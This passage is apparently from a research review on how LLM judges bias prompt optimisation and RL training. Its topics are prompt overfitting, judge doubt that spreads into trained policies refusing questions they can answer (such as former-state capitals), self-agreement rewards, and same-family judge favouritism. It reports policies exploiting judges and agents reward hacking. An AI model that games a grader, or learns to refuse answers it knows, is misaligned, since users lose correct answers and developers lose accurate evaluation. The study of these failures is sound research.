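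Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for similar changes in prompts for 148 writing requests with exact constraints. The optimiser TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65, and in other cases banned words the user had not objected to. Such changes make the check easier to pass but needlessly restrict the answer. GPT-4.1 flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for such changes, and 37% of those from PrefPO, which compares two outputs and revises the prompt that produced the worse one. No person checked these classifications. GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

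### Prompts tuned on a lenient judge and on a strict one

Reading a prompt does not always reveal whether it suits only one judge. Having a different judge score the answers it produces is a more direct test. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, ran this test on answers to open questions from Swiss law exams.

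The study compared Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, with DeepSeek-V3, a strict one. Four answering models each started with the benchmark's own prompt and revised it over six rounds, separately with each judge. In every round, the answering model read the judge's feedback on answers that had scored below their original level, described what was wrong and edited the prompt. The revisions used 60 questions, and another 240 were used to choose which version to keep. Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt on a scale from 0 to 100.

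| Answering model | Tuned on lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned on lenient, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt also improved the score from the judge it had not been tuned on. The two judges use the scale differently, so it is fairer to compare gains under the same judge. Under the strict judge, prompts tuned on the lenient judge gained an average of 6.7 points, and those tuned on the strict judge gained 4.2. Under the lenient judge, the same two groups gained 5.7 and 3.1. Tuning on the lenient judge worked better in seven of the eight comparisons, although the difference for Qwen3-32B under the strict judge is within the margin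 of error.

Elganayni and colleagues explain this by the feedback each judge wrote. The strict judge mostly criticised what answers should have left out, which led to prompts with prohibitions and rules about particular cases. One prompt, for example, named criminal-code articles that the model should not discuss in a defamation case. The lenient judge mostly criticised omissions, which led to prompts with flexible outlines for analysing any legal question. A prompt tuned on a combined score, which used the lowest of several judges' scores, did little better than the original. It gained 0.8 points on the combined score and 1.0 with the lenient judge, but lost 0.8 with the strict one. Elganayni and colleagues suggest that the judges' criticisms conflicted.

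The advice to tune on lenient judges goes beyond this evidence. The two judges differ in size and family as well as strictness, and each combination of judge and model had only one optimisation run. A lenient judge that accepts many wrong answers would also be a poor guide, as the experiments with empty answers showed.

### Do the gains hold with other judges and with people?

Other studies also found that most gains remain when a different judge scores the answers. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used Llama 3.3 to choose between prompts by comparing their answers. On a question-answering task, the same model scored answers from the resulting prompts 0.18 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than answers from an older method's prompts. Four judges from other model families scored the same answers, and the lead ranged from 0.09 to 0.20. But the older method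 also relies on a judge's preferences, so this comparison would not reveal an exaggeration common to both methods.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) compares the optimised prompt with the original on 12 unseen tasks. The gain was 0.069 when scored by judges from the family used in the optimisation and 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), the optimisation itself used a judge from another family. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the results matched or exceeded those of optimisation with the full reward on all four tasks; with Gemma-4, they did so on three. These figures somewhat overstate the results because they use the best of several variants for each task.

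The size of a gain is less dependable than its direction. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical chatbots from giving unsafe, overconfident answers. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the prompt reduced the rate of such answers by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano and by 13.1 according to Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt had not been tuned on either judge, so a smaller gain with a new judge does not prove that a prompt was overfitted to the old one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends always using a different judge or rubric for the final results than for the optimisation.

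A second judge may still share the first one's preferences, such as a preference for longer answers, so human ratings would be more convincing, but few studies have them. Wu and colleagues asked ten people to compare answers to 20 questions on which Llama 3.3 had scored the two methods differently, and on average 87% of the raters agreed with Llama's preference. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more thorough and legally plausible than before. All ten answers were also longer, and because the questions were chosen for their large gains, they are weak evidence about the other 2,531.

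## How a judge's doubt about one kind of question spreads

The shortcuts in the earlier cases were features of the answer, such as a "Key context" section or a preamble full of favoured terms. A judge can also be biased by the subject of the question. If it doubts correct answers on one subject more than on others, a policy trained against it may stop answering questions on that subject, including ones that were not in its training data. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of 814 training runs, demonstrates this.

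### Rewards for answering and for abstaining

The policies were a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They answered short factual questions from memory (closed-book questions) or replied "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above one half. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three collections (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open), with a penalty that kept the policy close to the untrained model. About 750 other questions were used for testing.

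Yue and Vance compared several kinds of grader:

- an answer key, which looks for the reference answer in the reply
- five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Granite families
- two better-informed judges: Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference answers, and the Qwen judge with them
- artificial graders with errors that Yue and Vance chose themselves
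- the policy's own answers from before training

Each of the five small judges estimates the probability that an answer is correct and accepts the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 49% of Llama's wrong answers to PopQA questions, so the policy had little reason to abstain. After training with this judge, the policy abstained on 1% of new questions and got 18% wrong. When trained with the answer key instead, it abstained on 10% and got 11% wrong.

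Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Other ways of making the judge stricter worked less well. Telling it to accept only answers it was certain of hardly changed its verdicts. Even with the reward for "I don't know" raised to 0.85, the Qwen policy gave twice as many wrong answers as it did when trained with the answer key.

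Before training, 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so any grader whose strict threshold accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of the right ones, and the judge's opinions determine which ones.

### Eleven rejected answers

The small judges doubted answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. To measure the effect, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former and 65 present-day states and kept them out of training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

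The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about former-state capitals, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of the present-day ones.

The table shows how the loss grew as the Qwen judge became stricter. The last column gives the loss in policies that abstained about equally often but had learned from an answer key with random rejections added.

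| Grader | Rejected, of the 12 training answers | New questions refused (%) | Known former-state capitals refused (%) | Same, with random rejections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 6 | 26 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 8 | 48 | 88 | 33 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 11 | 61 | 98 | 54 |

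So strictness alone explains part of the loss, but far from all of it. The other judges had similar effects. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 89 to 94% of the questions about capitals of former states after training with the Mistral, Gemma or OLMo judge. The Qwen policy refused 53 to 82%, depending on the judge.

The judge's doubt was mild. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strictest setting required more than 98%. On TriviaQA, the judge could itself answer at least two thirds of the questions on which it rejected a right answer, so it usually had the relevant knowledge.

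After training, the policy could also still name almost all the capitals, though it refused to answer more often. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained Llama from writing "I don't know" or similar phrases, it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

### Setting the twelve verdicts by hand

The judge also rejected many other answers, so these results do not prove that the twelve training answers caused the loss. Yue and Vance therefore replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts and edited only the entries for those twelve answers. They took the list from the setting at which the Qwen judge accepts as many answers as the key does.

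Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The three runs with all twelve accepted ranged from 0% to 13%, and those with all twelve rejected ranged from 79% to 100%.

A second version used the Mistral judge's verdicts at the strictest setting and rejected none, four, eight or all of the twelve. Llama's refusal rates were 31%, 85%, 91% and 97%, and the Qwen policy's were 15%, 41%, 81% and 76%. Changing four verdicts out of 750 was enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. Llama still refused 31% with none of the twelve rejected, so other rejections contributed too, though the two runs for that figure differed widely (9% and 54%).

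The rewards help explain why a judge's partial doubt becomes a policy's near-total refusal. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge would have accepted 13% of Llama's right answers about unseen former states and 86% of those about present-day ones. A policy that can recognise only the kind of question gets the most reward by refusing every question about former states, since 0.13 is less than 0.5, and answering every question about present-day ones. Trained policies came close to doing this. Of the capitals that Llama had right, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while the policy it trained refused 89% and 5%. However, when Yue and Vance tested a simple rule based on expected reward, it did not explain the differences between judges.

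Training can carry such a habit to new questions because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how an update on one question changes the choice between two verdicts on another. To a first approximation, the change depends on how closely the parameter updates for the two questions align. The updates for questions about Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary probably align well.

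Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show why errors without a common pattern have less effect. They reversed 20% of the correct rewards on mathematics problems and compared the resulting update with the update from the original rewards, using a measure that is 1 when both point in the same direction. The result was 1.01 for random reversals, within the margin of error of 1, and 0.29 when they reversed the same share according to answer length. The length-based errors had more effect because they added up across problems, whereas the random errors largely cancelled out.

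### Why accuracy and abstention rates miss the loss

In the test with hand-set verdicts, Llama abstained on 8% of ordinary new questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers. When the grader rejected them, Llama abstained on 6%, even though it had stopped answering almost all questions about former-state capitals. Only 11 of the 750 test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama had known, so refusing all of them adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the abstention rate, and small changes elsewhere can hide that increase.

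At stricter settings, the judge mainly affects which questions the policy refuses to answer. Out of every 100 new questions, policies trained by the strictest judges refused 25.5 whose answers they had known, and equally cautious policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The judge-trained policies refused more of the kinds of question the judges doubted and fewer of some other kinds.

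The reward can be just as uninformative. A stricter threshold, which accepted only as many answers as the key did, cut Llama's wrong answers on PopQA from 18% to 6% and barely changed its true reward (81.0 out of 100, against 81.7 with the default threshold). A developer would probably choose the stricter threshold, even though it lost 42% of the former-state capitals.

Yue and Vance recommend grouping questions by kind both before and after training. Before training, developers can collect the answers that the policy gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects in each group. Yue and Vance used this count to find a second lost category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". Policies trained by the strictest judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts. The rate was 42% with random rejections and 3% with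 the answer key. But the count is only a rough guide, because it did not predict the ranking of losses at the more lenient setting and can miss a small group inside a larger one. For example, capital questions as a whole had a low rejection rate because most concerned familiar countries.

### What stays with the training questions

What policies learn from verdicts on individual answers hardly carries over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no policy could detect. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, so the policies had memorised many of the wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36% of their wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

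The table compares several kinds of grader error by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions.

| Error | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
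| Rejects right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The form of an answer spreads because a policy can apply it to any question. With a grader that accepted most long wrong answers, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The spread can even make answers more accurate. The OLMo judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong became right.

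A grader's knowledge also spreads little. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where the answers disagree most, as often as the trained policy abstains. On a scale from 0 to 100, the policy trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, the one trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and the one trained with the judge that had reference answers scored 1.0 above it. The last two differences are within the margin of error. The main gain from training was that the policy could decide in one attempt, rather than 32, whether to abstain.

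With the three well-informed graders, 1.5 to 2.0% of answers changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5% changed from right to wrong. Similar changes occurred with a grader that had no knowledge of the answers, so Yue and Vance subtract those changes and attribute about one correction per hundred answers to the grader's knowledge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, also found that training hardly improves the choice of what to refuse. Of the questions that a trained model refused, 84.3% were ones it would have got wrong before training. For a rule that refused questions based on disagreement between the untrained model's samples, the figure was 84.6%. But training improved the answers themselves more than in Yue and Vance's study, with a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred questions answered. Yue and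 Vance's penalty for departing from the untrained model may explain some of this difference, since far more answers changed when they removed it.

### A majority of five judges

These judges shared one another's odd doubts, which limits how much a panel can correct. At the strictest setting, when one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. Some overlap is inevitable when every judge rejects around half of the right answers, but if their rejections had been independent, the figure would have been about 46% for the Qwen policy's answers and 62% for Llama's.

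Yue and Vance also trained both policies with a panel that accepted an answer if at least three of five judges did. They set the panel to accept 35% of answers, as they had the individual judges. It rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers from the Qwen policy and ten of those from the Llama policy. After training, the Qwen policy refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known and the Llama policy 95%, about as many as with the worst single judges.

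The panel was still more accurate than its members. Its AUC was 0.96 on the Qwen policy's answers and 0.90 on Llama's, while the best single judges reached 0.94 and 0.87. Voting removed some errors, but it can't remove a doubt that most members share.

The result depends partly on the strict setting. A more accurate panel can reject fewer right answers without accepting more wrong ones. When Yue and Vance loosened the panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges at the 50% setting, it rejected two of the twelve answers for the Qwen policy and four for Llama, while single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with this looser panel, but the earlier results suggest that even four rejections could make Llama lose much of the category.

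### Rewarding agreement with the untrained model

If a grader's knowledge has little effect on how the policy answers new questions, a grader with no knowledge may work nearly as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, whether or not it was true. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This took 24,000 short answers per training set, fewer than the 30,720 verdicts a judge may have to give in a single run.

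Across six combinations of policy and question collection, this reward scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. With this reward, the Qwen policy refused 9% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known, and the Llama policy refused 11%. Under the strictest Qwen judge, they refused 82% and 98%.

The method fails when the policy is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, the Qwen policy was right only 47% of the time when 20 to 25 of its samples agreed. Training on that agreement taught it to answer too often and left it 3.4 points below training on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but choosing that threshold requires some questions with known answers. A stricter rule also makes the policies lose more of the category. When all 32 samples had to agree, they lost 24% and 59% of the former-state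 capitals.

Better graders still outperformed the self-agreement reward on average, Sonnet by 2.0 points and the judge with reference answers by 3.1. Both also preserved the capitals, so the case for self-agreement holds mainly when the alternative is a small judge without reference answers.

It also matters that the samples came from the untrained policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement with the current policy's answers on mathematics problems. On one large problem set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, with the policy eventually giving almost the same final answer to every problem. Fixed labels from the untrained policy kept training stable. But Wilson and colleagues found that such labels reproduced much less of the update from true rewards than labels from the current policy did. This drawback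 matters more when the goal is to solve harder problems than when it is to learn when to abstain.

### Beyond closed-book questions

The guaranteed reward for abstaining seems to be important to this result. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, and abstaining earned no reward. The policy learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as with a sound checker. When the judge rejects a correct capital, the policy has no other correct answer to try, but it can always get a reward of 0.5 by answering "I don't know".

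Answer keys can cause the same problem. On NQ-open, the key rejected 37 to 39% of the answers that Sonnet counted as right in a separate check, because their wording differed from the key's. These rejections affected all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Here the training also damaged the models' knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked refusals, those policies were right on 4% of new questions, down from 26% before training. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO can reinforce only the abstentions.

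Refusals also spread in safety training, for a different reason. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn to associate harmless parts of dangerous requests with refusal, and then reject innocent requests that contain the same parts. The dangerous requests used in training do deserve refusal, whereas the judges in Yue and Vance's study rejected correct answers.

Both lost categories came from PopQA, and most results come from two to six runs each. In another 446 runs with three smaller policies, judges' rejections again spread to new questions, but more weakly. Yue and Vance also looked for similar doubts in open-ended writing, using 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. Neither of the two judges they tried rejected harmless answers much more often in one category than in the others. There was therefore no concentrated doubt for a policy to learn,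 and they did not train any policies on open-ended writing.

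## Do judges favour their own model family?

Yue and Vance's judges came from different developers but rated many of the same answers as doubtful. A judge may also be biased by which model wrote an answer. A developer who trains a Qwen model with a Qwen judge, or ranks GPT models with a GPT judge, needs to know whether the judge scores those models higher because they share its origin.

Three kinds of favouritism are easily confused. Self-preference means that a judge overrates its own answers. Same-family preference means that it overrates answers from other models in its family, as when a large Qwen model judges a small one. Preference leakage, a term from Li, Sun and colleagues' *Preference Leakage* (2025), means that a judge overrates a model trained on text written by the judge or another model in its family, even if the trained model belongs to a different family. All three are hard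 to measure, because the answers a judge prefers may actually be better.

### Strong answers make a judge look biased

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers. An answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders.

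A simple measure of bias is a judge's average support for its own family minus its average support for the other three. Each comparison splits one point, so a judge's averages for the four families add up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen an average of 0.620, so the other families averaged (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, and the difference is 0.160. For the Yi judge, the difference is 0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge is strongly biased and the Yi judge is impartial.

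But the judges as a group also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' ratings of the same answers. The table shows both measures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
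| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen and Yi turn out to get the same extra support from their own judges. A little algebra shows why the obvious measure misses this. The support that judge *j* gives to family *c* is

P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

where *b_c* is the general strength of the family's answers and *g_jc* is the judge's particular leaning towards them. For a family and its own judge, the obvious measure equals 4/3 × (b + g), while the comparison between judges equals 4/3 × g. Qwen's strong answers account for 0.084 of its 0.160. Yi's weak answers subtract 0.080, which hides its judge's preference.

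The average difference between judges was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Repeating the experiment with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points. The corrected measure for each judge also depends on how the other judges behave. When the other three judges favour their own families, they choose Llama less often, which makes the Llama judge appear to favour Llama more than it does. If each judge adds a fixed bonus for its own family in every comparison, the average bonus is about 5 points, and about 2 of Llama's 3.4 points come from the other judges' bonuses.

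This preference can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across the four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed. Family preference may not explain all of these changes, since removing one family from a balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

### Better answers or more familiar ones

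Answer quality does not seem to explain why judges favoured their own family. Researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Two of them agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched with the judges' verdicts. On these pairs, the odds that a judge supported an answer were 45% higher when the judge and the model that wrote it shared a family. If the preference reflected quality, adjusting for the human verdict should have reduced this figure, but it rose to 47%. The two researchers agreed only moderately, so smaller differences in quality could still play a part.

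Judges may also favour answers from their own family because the text is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, and a higher average means that the model can predict the text more easily. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave the tokens of same-family answers about twice the probability they gave those of other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

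This association may not be causal, because some other property might make an answer both easier for a judge to predict and more likely to be preferred. The 61% comes from comparing coefficients in two nonlinear regressions, so it isn't the share of the preference that familiarity causes. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality constant.

Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites an experiment by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to predictable text regardless of its source. That would make self-preference a special case of favouring familiar text. But Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own answers,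 and to the length of those answers, than to predictability.

Position bias was a separate fault in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Indecision alone can't explain rates this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p*, regardless of order, gives different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q* changes its winner with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88.

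Averaging over both orders cancels this fault, because a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as a tie. But it also discards any family preference on those pairs. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the same-family effect was 21.1 points, but this is not a better estimate, because the Qwen judge contributed many more of these pairs than the Gemma judge.

### Mixed results from other designs

In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and rated one another's answers, and people rated every answer too. The study used a regression to estimate how much higher each judge scored its own answers and those of other models in its family, after using the human ratings to control for quality and allowing for the judge's general leniency. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their family,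 while Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, but Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The effects were small, though a typical one was about as large as the gap in quality between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested self-preference more strictly by using tasks with checkable answers. According to summaries by Awuni and colleagues and by Pombal and colleagues, some of the apparent self-preference was justified because the judge's own answer was better, but judges also tended to choose their own answer when it was objectively worse.

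*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) expresses a judge's net bias towards its own answers as unearned credit minus unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the judge chooses it in 90% of those pairs and 40% of the others. Unearned credit, the share of all pairs in which the judge chooses its own worse answer, is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Unrecognised merit, the share in which it rejects its own better answer, is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. The net bias is 0.05, which is small even though the judge wrongly chooses its own answer in 40% of the pairs where that answer is worse.

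Even that 40% might reflect general leniency. Pombal and colleagues therefore divide a judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its false-positive rate on those of unrelated models. Their twelve judges assessed one requirement at a time, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a program passes a particular test. On the programming tasks, most judges had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this is a ratio of small rates. Its ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and zero in the fourth, so hard cases alone do not explain the high overall figure. On the tasks with written instructions, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly, as Awuni and colleagues' judges did.

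Pombal and colleagues report similar results for families, but their medical data show that a judge can favour itself without favouring its relatives. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges and corrected for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and underrated its relative gpt-oss-120b by 1.5. They also write that Gemma judges tend to overestimate other Gemma models, but a Qwen judge overrated the smallest Gemma model by 4.9 points, more than the two larger Gemma judges did (3.1 and 4.4). When judges are compared on the same candidate model, only the smallest Gemma judge clearly favoured its relatives.

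Several other studies compare judges on the same answers:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers by their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Each family's two answers included one by the judge itself, so self-preference may explain much of this.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest same-family leniency among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It hardly affected the comparison between models.
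- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges raised their relatives' win rates by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge lowered its relative's by 2.8.
- *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no detectable DeepSeek family bias. DeepSeek v3.2 scored answers by its relative DeepSeek R1 0.128 lower than Gemini 3 Flash did. For other models' answers, the gap was almost the same, at 0.114 to 0.122.
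- Prasad and colleagues checked whether their Claude and GPT judges were more lenient about reward hacking by agents of their own family. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

Žatuchin also found no clear self-preference in data from an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. A model chose its own text only 1.9 points more often than the text's general appeal would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models favoured machine-written text, and each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time. A researcher who compared only one model with people could easily mistake this shared preference for self-preference.

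Knowing a judge's family therefore isn't enough to predict the direction of its bias. Llama judges showed little or no family preference in three of the four studies that tested them. Qwen judges favoured their family in Awuni and colleagues' experiment but not in the one on stories. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found similar variety in self-preference among 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answer, nine favoured the other and three were nearly neutral.

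### When the judge's relative wrote the training data

Developers often train a small model to imitate a stronger one's answers, and a model closely related to the stronger one may later judge the small model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of a Mistral model and a Qwen model, which they call students, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then each acted as a judge and compared the students.

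The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a share of that average. If the GPT judge gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and the Gemini judge gives the same GPT student 40%, the score is 20%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for the Qwen students. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased. Both high scores involve Gemini, so most of the bias may come from Gemini.

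The closer the relationship between the judge and the author of the training data, the higher the score:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author of the data trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The judges favoured their own students' answers, but did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. A small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart with 82% accuracy, so the students had picked up recognisable patterns from their teachers. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. Because this experiment changed the text itself, it is better evidence than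 the adjustment for predictability that style causes part of the bias, provided the rewriting left the quality unchanged.

Li and colleagues also trained a student on a judge's preferences between pairs of answers, rather than on the judge's own text. The leakage score was only 5.2%. This setup is closer to using a judge as a reward, and the result suggests that a model picks up less of a judge's style from its preferences than from its writing.

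### When the judge supplies the reward

Same-family preference could matter less in training than in ranking different models. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a constant bonus for the policy's family would cancel out and have no effect on training. It would also have no effect on a choice among several answers from one model. The preference can influence training only if some of the policy's answers get a larger bonus than others. If the preference comes from familiarity, the most predictable answers would gain most, and the policy would learn to write more of them.

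Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not test this. There is little evidence from training, and no experiment described here varies the model families of both the policy and the judge while keeping the judges equally accurate.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the judge's origin. The policies, a small Llama and a small Qwen model, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each judge was a copy of the policy's original model, made to favour one animal, for example by an instruction that it loved elephants. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to the list, a direct measure of how familiar the list was to the judge. Kim and Choi compared pairs of GRPO runs that differed only in the judge's favourite animal.

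After 80 steps, the policy's own preference had shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of policy, task and animals, although the lists never mentioned animals. The shift was small and rarely changed which animal the policy named when asked. Kim and Choi detected no shift in any of the 46 combinations when the judge came from the other family, and none with larger judges, even ones from the policy's own family. All these judges' preferences affected their scores, but different models favoured different lists. The effect thus seems to require the judge and policy to be nearly the same model, not just from the same family. With same-model judges, the reward also pushed the policies towards their most typical outputs, as the familiarity account predicts.

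On more ordinary tasks, the judge's family has made little difference. *DRT* (2026) trained a model to reason about images and video with rewards from a Qwen judge. When judges from two other families scored the same answers at three points in training, the advantages computed from their scores correlated with those from the Qwen judge's scores at 0.88 to 0.90. The final policy's accuracy also depended little on the judge's family. But the judges had reference solutions and a detailed rubric, so their own preferences had less room to affect the scores.

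In Yue and Vance's study, the strict Qwen judge did not favour its own model family. Both policies lost more of the former-state capitals under it than under any other single judge. Wang's Qwen policies exploited a Qwen judge less deeply than they exploited Llama and OLMo judges of similar size, but the Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the three.

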